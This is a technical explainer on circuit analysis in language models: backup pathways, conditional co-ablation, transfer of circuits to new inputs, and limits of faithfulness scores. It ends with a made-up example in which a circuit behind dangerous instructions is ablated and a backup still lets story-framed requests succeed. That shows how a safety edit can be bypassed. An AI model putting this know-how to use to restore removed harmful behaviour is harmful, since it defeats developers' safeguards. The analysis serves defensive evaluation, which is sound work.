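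Restoring the backup's input from feature b, which records the question mark, would work better. If we restore the clean value of b there and leave everything else corrupted, the primary pathway outputs 0, so the gate is open and the backup adds 3. Denoising can therefore find a silent backup if the search restores the connections into it as well as its output.

#### Combining the two directions

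Chen, Yang and colleagues run both a noising search and a denoising search. They label a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both find it. The combined circuit contains all three. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would contain many ADDER connections that the denoising circuit left out, and these would be mislabeled as parts of AND gates.

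The researchers added this procedure to three existing search methods and tested it on GPT-2 small. They used the IOI task, a task that involves choosing a later year, and a task that involves choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from the model damaged the behaviour more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit had left out less of the ability. The difference was largest for the gradient-based method, as we'd expect if noising makes that method miss OR gates entirely.

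The combined procedure also gave more consistent results. Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, they tested a method that learns which connections to keep, and its pairs disagreed on about 510 fewer connections with the combined procedure than with noising alone. This method's starting values affect which input of an OR gate it keeps. For the gradient-based method, the reduction was only about 15, because it leaves out both inputs every time and so was already more consistent.

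On the IOI task, the OR gates mostly joined heads that Wang and colleagues had labeled with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This supports the interpretation that parts joined by an OR gate can stand in for each other. In a separate check, removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output.

The number of OR gates, however, depends heavily on the search method. A greedy search found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds, while the method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections, so we can't use these counts to measure how redundant GPT-2 small is. The mathematical argument also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, but most parts of a transformer act through other parts.

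The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate, and they describe their contribution as mostly theoretical. However, the theory predicts equal faithfulness scores, and a better test for backups is to see what happens when parts are missing.

### Conditional co-ablation

Researchers who already know the primary pathway can search for its backups more directly. Conditional co-ablation, a method from July 2026, ranks every other component by how much more its removal matters once the primary pathway is gone. It works in four steps:

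1. Run the intact model and record its output.
2. Remove each candidate component alone and record how much the output changes.
3. Remove the primary set, then remove each candidate as well, and record how much the output changes because of the candidate.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The result is the candidate's conditional growth. On "Where is the station?", the toy model gives these values:

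| Candidate | Effect of removal from the intact model | Effect of removal once the primary is gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup whose gate reads the primary's output | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup whose gate reads the sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part that never affects the score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three candidates, two backups and an irrelevant part, look the same in the intact model. Gradients don't distinguish them either, because a small change to a backup behind a closed gate doesn't affect the score. Removing the primary distinguishes the backup that responds to the primary's output from the irrelevant part, but it doesn't reveal the backup whose gate depends on the sentence.

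For a language model, the method measures the change over the whole vocabulary instead of in a single score. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, the size of the change is

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting v̄ ignores any shift that raises all the logits equally, since that wouldn't change the model's predictions. The method then averages the sizes over the prompts.

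Conditional growth can also distinguish a backup from a suppressor. After the primary is ablated, removing a backup has a larger effect than before, so its growth is positive, while removing a suppressor has a smaller effect, so its growth is negative. As with direct effects, this works only if the ablation deletes the primary's signal instead of reversing it.

#### Recovering the IOI backups

The developers tested the method on the IOI circuit, where they could compare its ranking with the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They gave it the three name movers as the primary set. The ranking had a ROC-AUC of 0.941, so a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. A random ranking would score 0.5, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.815.

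Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, scored only 0.758, because heads that matter all the time also rank high on that measure. Removing other sets of heads with similar depths and effects on the output lowered recovery of the IOI backups to 0.40, so these backups don't simply respond to any damage.

The ranking had a ROC-AUC of 0.941, but its top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups on average, and its top 20 included about six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be backups that Wang and colleagues missed, since they chose their eight by direct effect on the answer. The ROC-AUC was still 0.94 when the primary set contained only one of the three name movers, so the result doesn't depend on knowing the whole primary pathway.

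Rescaling by layer normalisation, which can look like compensation, doesn't explain the result. When the developers held the scale at its value in the intact model, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

They also tested whether the model relies on the heads they found. After removing the name movers, they froze the top eight heads at their values from the intact run, so the heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead.

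Removing groups of heads together gave a real example of the toy model's pattern. With no heads removed, the logit difference was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28 and removing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. About half of the original difference still remained, so these two groups don't account for all of the model's preference for the right name.

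#### Completing the circuit

Adding the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups cut its incompleteness from 0.75 to 0.21. Incompleteness here is the difference between how much the circuit loses and how much the full model loses when the name movers are removed. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.81, and the circuit with Wang and colleagues' backup heads scored 0.28. These scores are for one choice of K, the name movers, so they aren't comparable with the 3.09 from the greedy search for the worst K.

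A low incompleteness score doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. In one comparison, heads chosen only for their effect after the removal lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.18, while those chosen by conditional growth lowered it to 0.24. Yet the effect-only ranking was much worse at finding the known backups. The developers therefore also removed the chosen heads along with the name movers and compared the damage with that from removing the known backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, only somewhat closer than the 1.27 for random heads.

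The evidence outside GPT-2 small is weaker because nobody has a list of known backups for other models. Conditional co-ablation was tested on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, which had to continue repeated sequences. The four strongest induction heads were removed first, then the heads that each method selected. In all eight models, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing randomly selected heads. Averaged over model families, however, one gradient-based method that used only the intact model did about as well. Conditional co-ablation looks most useful when a backup is nearly silent, as several of the IOI backups are.

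### Searching again after removing the circuit

Conditional co-ablation ranks individual components, but an alternative route might consist of many connections that matter only together. A simple way to look for one is to delete the circuit from the model and run the original search on what is left. If the search finds another circuit that performs the task well, the model has a second route.

This is stricter than the search in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which let the second circuit keep some of the first one's connections.

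Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran such a search and found no strong backup. They studied how models predict whether the next noun refers to a person or a thing. A word such as "engineer" is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a word such as "storm" is likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". They measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things.

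Punzo and colleagues found circuits for this task in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Each circuit reached at least 85% faithfulness, using 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the others. Ablating only the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models, while ablating other groups of 20 reduced it far less. They then removed the 20 most important connections and searched again, and did the same after removing the entire circuit. Neither search found a strong backup in any of the models.

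This is evidence that backups are more common in some tasks than in others. It fits Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that models compensate for some kinds of heads and not others. But there are several reasons not to conclude from it that these models have no other route.

One of the highest-scoring connections ran from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Any backup would probably need that information too, so a search that starts by deleting this connection could rule out a completely separate route, but not a later part that takes over from another later part. Removing the late MLPs that write the answer, while keeping the first MLP, would be a better test for that kind of backup.

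The search method also affects which pathways are found. Punzo and colleagues used a gradient-based method to rank connections and looked for a circuit strong enough to stand out. A response spread thinly over many heads, like the one Gupta and colleagues measured in the largest Pythia model, might not produce such a circuit. Punzo and colleagues say that their circuits aren't complete or unique descriptions and that other metrics, prompts or interventions might reveal different structures.

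The prompts were also narrow. They all used the same passive construction, and the researchers kept only those for which the model gave the right kind of answer. If a backup is active mainly when the primary pathway works poorly, this filtering may have removed some of the prompts most likely to reveal it.

### What to run first

Someone with a sufficient circuit could run these checks roughly in order of cost:

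1. Remove each class of component from both the circuit and the full model, then compare them. Do the same with the whole circuit. Each comparison takes only two measurements on the test prompts. If the model copes much better than the circuit, something outside the circuit is compensating.
2. Use each class that the model can do without as the primary set for conditional co-ablation. This takes about two runs per candidate, or 284 for GPT-2 small with the name movers removed. With 48 prompts on one GPU, the developers needed about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.
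3. Check the leading candidates by comparing their direct effects before and after the removal, and by freezing them at their intact values. Hold the normalisation fixed to rule out rescaling.
4. Add the confirmed backups to the circuit, remove the enlarged set and repeat. The effects measured in the intact model don't change, so each repeat costs about half as much.
5. Search the original model by denoising as well as noising, which takes about twice as long as noising alone. Then remove the circuit and search again, for the price of another full search.
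6. Run a greedy search for the set K that makes the circuit and the model differ most. For 26 heads, adding one at a time means testing at most 351 sets, each in both the circuit and the model.

Any of these steps is worth repeating with a second ablation method, since a part that looks like a backup under zero ablation may not under mean ablation. Researchers will probably find a gap in most circuits at the last step, as happened with IOI, so a large gap there is more useful as something to investigate than as a reason to reject the circuit. A large gap in the first step is more serious because the researcher chose those sets in advance.

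If none of the checks finds anything, the model is much less likely to have a compact backup that responds to the loss of the primary pathway on these inputs. The result is only weak evidence about other inputs. Punzo and colleagues tried their circuits on passive sentences from another dataset, with names instead of common nouns as the possible answers. The full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits were right only 5% to 52% of the time. Something outside the circuits was producing many of the correct answers, even though the search for backups on the original sentences had found no strong ones. That something is not necessarily a backup, because the new task may require parts that the old one didn't.

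In the toy model, removing the primary pathway never reveals a backup whose gate depends on the input sentence. Denoising could reveal it by adding the question-mark feature to a run on "The station is closed." without adding the question-word feature. This has the same effect as giving the model a sentence like "You're leaving tomorrow?", so anyone who knew to separate the two features could test such a sentence directly.

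## How to test a circuit on inputs it was not found on

The searches in the previous section mostly change a model's internals, not its prompts. To test whether a circuit still describes the model on new inputs, researchers have to run both on those inputs and compare the results. Only a few studies have done this, and fewer have traced a mismatch to its cause.

### IOI prompts that repeat both names

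The best-understood case is again the IOI circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on prompts that break one of its assumptions, namely that only the wrong name appears twice. One version inserts a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives the drink. A longer version inserts two such sentences, so Mary appears three times and John twice.

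They ran 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one:

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with restored paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| One extra sentence | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two extra sentences | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model becomes much less sure of the answer as Mary's name recurs, but the circuit doesn't. For a single prompt, a logit difference of 1.23 makes "Mary" about 3.4 times as probable as "John", while 3.17 makes it about 24 times as probable. The ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's rises from 0.90 on the original prompts to 1.29 and then 2.59. (Wang and colleagues also got 1.23 for the full model, but with one extra sentence and different templates.)

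Wang and colleagues had left open whether the circuit alone makes the same mistakes as the model on such prompts. It mostly doesn't, since its accuracy on them is nearly perfect. The circuit therefore no longer describes the model on these prompts, but scoring it only on correct answers would hide this because its accuracy is so high.

The verbal description of the circuit errs in the opposite direction. If the model simply suppressed repeated names, it would have no preference after one extra sentence and would favour "John" after two, because Mary is then the most repeated name. The model still favours "Mary" in both cases.

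#### What the circuit leaves out

Nainani and colleagues traced the mismatch to the paths that the test ablates. In the published circuit, the duplicate token heads receive input from the second "John" but not from the other words, because those paths had little effect on the original prompts. The new prompts also contain a second "Mary", but the test ablates the paths from it because they are outside the circuit. The duplicate token heads then carry a signal only about "John", which always steers the name movers away from that name. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject.

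The effect starts in a duplicate token head, L3H0 (head 0 in layer 3), which treats the two repeated names about equally in the intact model but favours John in the circuit. Two induction heads, L5H5 and L5H9, and the S-inhibition head L8H6 show the same pattern. In the circuit, L8H6 attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary", while in the intact model it attends to both about equally. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the intact model, which may be why the model still usually gets the answer right.

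When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell from 2.72 to 1.62. The full model's is 2.12, so the circuit was only slightly closer to it, and was now too low instead of too high. The evidence is much better for the longer prompts, where restoring 20 connections reduced the circuit's logit difference from 3.17 to 0.97, compared with 1.23 for the model.

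They also searched for new circuits on the new prompts, using the method that had produced the original. The new circuits contained the same 26 heads. The number of connections rose from 110 to 120 with one extra sentence and 130 with two, and all the original connections remained. From this they conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but someone relying on the published connections would overestimate the model's margin on the longest prompts by almost 2 logits.

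The omitted paths are a source of interference, not a backup. The original prompts have no second "Mary", so the paths carry nothing about one there. They become important because the text has changed, not because the name movers have stopped working. They also work against the right answer, whereas a backup that took over from the name movers would support it.

The study can't rule out a backup on these prompts either. Its search measured each head's effect while the name movers were running, so it could have missed a head that responds only when they are removed.

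### Searching for the worst inputs

Nainani and colleagues knew which assumption they wanted to break. Researchers who have no particular assumption in mind can try many inputs and examine those on which the circuit and the model disagree most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this with three published circuits, the IOI circuit, the greater-than circuit and the docstring circuit. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The docstring circuit predicts which parameter comes next in the documentation of a Python function.

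For each task, one study sampled 1,000 prompts to run and 1,000 to supply values for resample ablation, then tested all one million pairs. It scored each pair by KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token are from the full model's. KL divergence is 0 when the two agree over the whole vocabulary and has no upper limit.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
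|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit performed best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. These cases were also predictable, since they combined a starting year such as 94, which allows few later years, with a replacement prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any.

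The worst cases for the IOI circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit might be inactive in ordinary contexts but become active when a romantic object appears. If so, tests on a narrow set of inputs could miss this pathway. But they didn't look for these parts, and their prompts used only eight objects, so this is still a guess.

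In seven of the ten worst cases for the docstring circuit, the replacement values came from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" even though its own prompt had no such parameter. The wrong answer therefore came from the ablation, although it may still show that parts outside the circuit matter. When a circuit fails under resample ablation, it's worth running the same prompt with replacement values from several other prompts before concluding that the prompt caused the failure.

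#### How many inputs to try

A search like this needs only 59 random prompts to find, with 95% confidence, a divergence at least as high as the 95th percentile for all prompts. If 5% of prompts produce a divergence above some value, the chance that 59 random prompts include none of them is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. The same calculation gives 299 prompts for the 99th percentile.

The largest value in a small sample could be far above the percentile it is supposed to bound. More prompts allow a tighter bound, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a general formula for the number required. If x is the true value at percentile p, and x̂ is the value at the slightly higher percentile p + ε in a sample of n prompts, then

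probability that x̂ ≥ x is at least 1 − exp(−2nε²)

This simple version overstates how many prompts are needed. By their exact calculation, 1,049 prompts are enough for the sixth-largest divergence, rather than the largest, to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence.

These guarantees hold only for the kind of prompts in the sample. If every prompt mentions one of eight objects, testing even a million of them wouldn't bound the divergence on prompts that mention a ninth. Worst-case testing is therefore useful for finding weak points within a known set of inputs, and those may suggest which new inputs to write.

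### Transfer between variants of a task

Neither study shows how often circuits fail when a task changes slightly. Rai and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, finding which object is in a box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. Each comparison changed one aspect of the prompts, such as the number of people, the word order, or whether people were identified by names or letters. They found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the circuits on each other's variants. They left out tasks that a model couldn't do well enough.

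A low score on a new variant could mean only that the variant is hard to capture with any circuit of that size. They therefore compared each transferred circuit with the circuit for the target variant, on the same 200 test prompts. The transfer from variant i to variant j failed if

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) > the larger of εᵢ and εⱼ

where f is faithfulness, Cᵢ is the circuit for variant i and Dⱼ is the test set for variant j. The noise threshold, ε, is how much a circuit's score on its own variant can vary by chance. To estimate it, they drew two random resamples of the test prompts, recorded the difference between the two scores, repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points, and the highest was 21.9.

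They tested 136 pairs of variants in both directions:

| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 93 had at least one failure. The largest drop highlighted was from 0.93 to 0.27, between questions about the first object and the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions got further apart.

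These totals are not a general failure rate. The object task provides 101 of the pairs, all from two models, while every pair in the repeated-sequence task transferred both ways. A shortfall just above the threshold counts as a failure, just as a loss of 66 points does. The threshold accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search, which might return a somewhat different circuit from other prompts of the same kind.

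Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. A one-way failure is harder to interpret because one circuit might contain everything the other needs and more, or the two might be different mechanisms that share some parts.

#### Adding the new inputs to the search

When a circuit fails on new inputs, researchers can search again on a mixture of old and new ones. The resulting circuit may work on both, but that doesn't show whether they share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues tried this in Llama with two unrelated tasks, addition and objects in boxes. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the object task, and the object circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on objects. It was mostly a combination of the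 single-task circuits, since 98% of its connections appeared in at least one of them.

The combined circuit may be good enough for predicting the model's answers. It is less useful for disabling one behaviour, because its score doesn't show which parts belong to which mechanism.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, this grouping mostly separated the two variants' prompts. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method seems to detect only the clearest differences.

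### Different circuits for the same mechanism

A failed transfer can also suggest specialisation where there is none. In the copying task described earlier, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections but apparently the same mechanism, a mismatch they call phantom specialization. In Pythia-1.4B, they also found that circuits for rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but accuracy was only 71.7% in the other direction.

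They attribute this to circuit size. The circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. In a grammar task where circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' one-way transfers in quite the same way, because they gave every circuit 5% of the model's connections. But 5% might be more than an easy variant needs and less than a hard one needs, which could have a similar effect.

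Comparing the circuits' connections doesn't resolve the question. In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits found on tokens of similar frequency shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for tokens of different frequency, so token frequency accounted for little of the difference between circuits. Among the circuits that Rai and colleagues compared, median overlap was 54% when transfer worked both ways and 55% when it worked only one way, so overlap couldn't separate those cases. Median overlap was lower, at 45%, for the seven pairs where transfer failed both ways.

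The two studies are compatible because replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule unchanged, while moving from two people to three, or from the first box to the eighth, may require something extra. Together they suggest looking for another pathway when a circuit fails to transfer, but not when the circuits found on the two kinds of input merely differ in their connections. Repeating the search on the original kind of input shows how much circuits differ even when the kind of input stays the same.

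Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn about a common shortcut in testing, which is to keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit instead of only those the search selected. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On new inputs, the shortcut could leave omitted paths running and hide the failure the test is meant to detect.

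### Scores that don't measure agreement with the model

Some papers report that circuits work well on shifted inputs but measure something other than whether the circuits match the model. For example, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that adding or removing a few examples can change which circuit a search returns. Its method deletes examples at random, repeats the search 1,000 times, and keeps only the parts that nearly every search selects.

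This comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the method keeps a part that appears in more than a share τ of the searches, and deletes each example with probability p, the decision about that part stays the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The image experiments used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. With p = 0.99, used for some language tasks, it covers 59 changes. In both cases these are changes to the set of examples used to find the circuit, and the guarantee doesn't cover how the circuit behaves on new inputs.

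One study found circuits for 100 kinds of object in ResNet-101, an image classifier, using ordinary photographs, then tested them separately on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs collected because they fool image classifiers. The certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 60% for circuits found by the same search without certification.

The full model was only 7% accurate on these images, so a circuit that is right 94% of the time must disagree with the model on at least 87% of them. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would have scored 100% on the crocodile images. The result may show that the circuits contain useful features for recognising objects, but they fail badly as explanations of what ResNet-101 does with these images.

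The gap is smaller on language tasks. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, GPT-2 small was 79% accurate, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. Here too, the more accurate circuit is further from the model's accuracy.

#### Faithfulness can favour the worse circuit

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model, but it can still lead researchers to choose the circuit that agrees less often with the model's answers. Geng and colleagues found this among circuits from automatic searches. They also found it when they took published circuits, swapped some parts for others from outside the circuit, and compared pairs of equal size. On the IOI task, the circuit with the higher faithfulness agreed with the model less often in 6.1% of these pairs under resample ablation, 24.7% under mean ablation and 19.5% under zero ablation. In those zero-ablation pairs, its agreement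 was 15 percentage points lower on average.

The prompts were new but of the same kind as before, so this result isn't evidence about distribution shift. Still, there is no obvious reason why faithfulness would rank circuits more reliably on unfamiliar inputs. A useful second measure is how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, including when the model is wrong. This measure is imperfect because Geng and colleagues still had to use resample ablation to run the circuits.

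#### Predicting whether the model will generalise

Similarity between circuits may also help predict how accurate a model will be on new kinds of input. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared the circuits that image classifiers use for the same classes in different styles of picture. Their score is

average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

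If the similarity between a model's circuits for the same class, such as "dog", averages 0.8 across styles, and the similarity between its circuits for different classes averages 0.3, the score is the difference, 0.5. A low score means the circuits for a class change with the style, or the circuits for different classes are similar.

Across 48 classifiers, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on an unfamiliar style was 0.88. The best of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score ranks models correctly given enough kinds of input, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, an assumption they checked only by experiment.

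The score predicts how accurate a model will be, not how well a circuit will match it. A model can become less accurate on new inputs while its circuit reproduces every mistake, or stay accurate because a backup that the circuit leaves out takes over. Still, the result is a reason to extract circuits on several kinds of input before relying on any one circuit, as long as circuits from different kinds of input differ more than circuits from repeated searches on the same kind.

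### Possible causes of a failed transfer

When a circuit matches the model on the original inputs but not on new ones, a backup is only one of several possible causes:

| Cause | Example | What to expect on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backup pathway | The toy model on "You're leaving tomorrow?" | The primary pathway contributes little, and another route produces the behaviour |
| Ordinary omitted path | The connections from the second "Mary" | The primary pathway still works, and the omitted path strengthens or weakens its effect |
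| Another mechanism | Perhaps the pairs of variants that failed both ways | A route that couldn't have handled the original inputs does the task |
| Interference between weights | The "utions" connection described below | A connection with no useful purpose affects the answer |
| The ablation | The "file" parameter in the docstring task | The mismatch depends on which values replace the ablated ones |

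More than one explanation can apply. In the IOI prompts with two Marys, the model's confidence falls because of paths that the circuit omits. Ablating those paths keeps the circuit's confidence from falling.

#### Interference between weights

Superposition can also create unwanted connections, because a component that reads one feature may respond slightly to others that share directions with it in the residual stream. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these connections as a central problem in moving from explaining a single answer to describing a model in general.

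A later note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, gives an example from a one-layer transformer. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The prediction is still right because other paths in the model outweigh this connection.

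The note measures the effectiveness of such connections, which is how much each one changes the model's output, and their helpfulness, which is how much worse the model's predictions become without it. The "utions" connection is large but has very little effect on the output, and that effect is harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 0.01.

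These measurements all come from training data. On unusual text, the paths that normally outweigh a connection like this might be weaker, so the connection could affect the answer. A circuit found on ordinary text would not include it, and it wouldn't be a backup, because training never favoured it for any function. Whether this happens often enough to matter is unknown.

### A test for a backup

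To attribute a failure to a backup, we have to show that the primary pathway is weak on the failing inputs and that the behaviour depends on the suspected backup. None of the studies above did both. The test would go like this:

1. Collect inputs on which the model shows the behaviour but the circuit doesn't. Keep only those that fail under at least two kinds of ablation, and under several replacement prompts if one of them is resample ablation.
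2. In the intact model, compare the primary pathway's contribution on these inputs with its contribution on the original ones. It should be much smaller.
3. Do the same for the suspected backup. Its contribution should be close to zero on the original inputs and clearly positive on the failing ones.
4. Ablate the suspected backup alone on the failing inputs. The behaviour should disappear.
5. Ablate it alone on the original inputs, where little should change. On the failing inputs, also ablate other components from similar layers, which should do less damage.

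The toy model, which adds 3 to a score for a question word and has a backup that responds to a question mark, would pass:

| Sentence | Primary | Backup | Model's score | Score with the backup ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is the station?" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "You're leaving tomorrow?" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The test works even when the backup's gate reads the sentence, unlike a search that ablates the primary pathway.

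The ablation in step 4 isn't enough to identify a backup, because many components, such as the first MLP, may be necessary for a behaviour without being backups. Step 5 would expose these components, since ablating them would make the model fail on the original inputs too.

Step 2 can be difficult when the primary pathway prepares information for later heads instead of writing the answer itself, because its direct effect is then zero on every input. Ablating the pathway wouldn't be conclusive either, since another part of the network might compensate. Researchers could instead check whether the pathway's internal activity has changed, such as whether the duplicate token heads still attend to the earlier mention of a name.

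#### Interpreting other results

If the primary pathway is as active as usual, the suspected backup isn't acting as one on those inputs. It may be an ordinary path that the circuit omits, especially if ablating it moves the model's output towards the circuit's prediction. The connections from the second "Mary" seem to be an example. Restoring them lowers the circuit's margin, and the name movers are still the main heads that write the answer.

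Researchers could tell an ordinary path from interference by ablating the connection on a large sample of training text. If the model's predictions get worse, the connection is useful on that text. If they stay the same or improve, the connection is probably interference.

If the primary pathway is weak but the behaviour survives ablating the suspected backup, the suspected backup may be the wrong part, or one of several. Another backup could replace it, just as it replaced the primary pathway. The backup could also be spread over many heads, so ablating a few would reduce the behaviour only slightly. Conditional co-ablation on the failing inputs, removing the suspected backup first, could find the rest.

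A backup is hardest to distinguish from a separate mechanism, which can pass all five steps if it is inactive on the original inputs. You can also ablate the primary pathway on the original inputs. If the suspected backup takes over, it is a backup on those inputs too. If it doesn't, it may be unable to handle those inputs, or it may be a backup whose gate depends on the text.

The distinction matters little for predicting the model's answers, since the circuit has to include the missing route in either case. It matters more when someone disables the primary pathway to remove an unwanted behaviour. A backup that responds when the pathway is disabled could restore the behaviour on the original inputs, while a separate mechanism would preserve it only on the kind of input it handles.

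## How far to rely on a circuit that may have backups

How much a missed backup matters depends on what the circuit is used for. Missing a silent backup doesn't make a description of how a model handles a fixed set of prompts less accurate, because the backup contributes nothing on those prompts. But the same backup could restore a behaviour that someone has tried to remove.

| Use | What sufficiency alone supports | What to add |
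|---|---|---|
| Describing behaviour on known inputs | These parts can produce the behaviour on these inputs | Agreement on individual prompts, a second ablation method, and completeness tests before calling the circuit the whole mechanism |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | A guess worth testing | A comparison of circuit and model on a sample of the new inputs |
| Removing a behaviour | A place to start cutting | A search for backups with the primary pathway removed, and tests of the edited model on other kinds of prompt |
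| Supporting a safety claim | Very little | All of the above, attempts to bring the behaviour back, and checks while the model is in use |

### Describing and predicting

A circuit that is sufficient on known inputs may not be the only, or even the main, way the model produces the behaviour on those inputs, since two largely separate circuits can pass the same test. For many purposes, it is enough to know that the circuit can produce the behaviour. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a transformer could do some task can learn that from one sufficient circuit.

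Using a circuit to predict the model's answers on new prompts requires more evidence. About two-thirds of the pairs of task variants that Rai and colleagues compared had a failed transfer in at least one direction, so a high score on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of a high score on a slightly different kind. Testing the circuit on a random sample of the new prompts gives better evidence. If the circuit and the model give the same answer on all n of them, then with 95% confidence they disagree on no more than about 3/n of prompts of that kind. That limit is about 3% for 100 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000.

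Anyone who can run the model on the new prompts doesn't need a circuit to see what it does. The circuit helps predict what the model will do on prompts that nobody has run, but the 3/n limit applies to those prompts only if the sample resembles them.

### Removing an unwanted behaviour

Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions when someone asks for them directly. A developer uses 200 direct requests to find a circuit sufficient for this behavior, then permanently ablates the circuit's primary pathway. The edited model refuses all 200 requests.

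A made-up breakdown shows how the behaviour could survive elsewhere. The margin is the logit of a word that begins a compliant answer minus the logit of a word that begins a refusal, so the model complies when the margin is positive.

| Request | Primary pathway | Backup | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, intact model | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Direct, edited model | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
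| Set in a story, intact model | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Set in a story, edited model | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The backup responds to the edit on both kinds of request, but it is strong enough to restore the behaviour only in stories. Counting refusals on the direct requests can't reveal the backup, because the model refuses whether the margin is −0.5 or −1. But the edit removed a direct effect of 4 and the margin fell by only 3.5, which is a warning that something made up the other 0.5.

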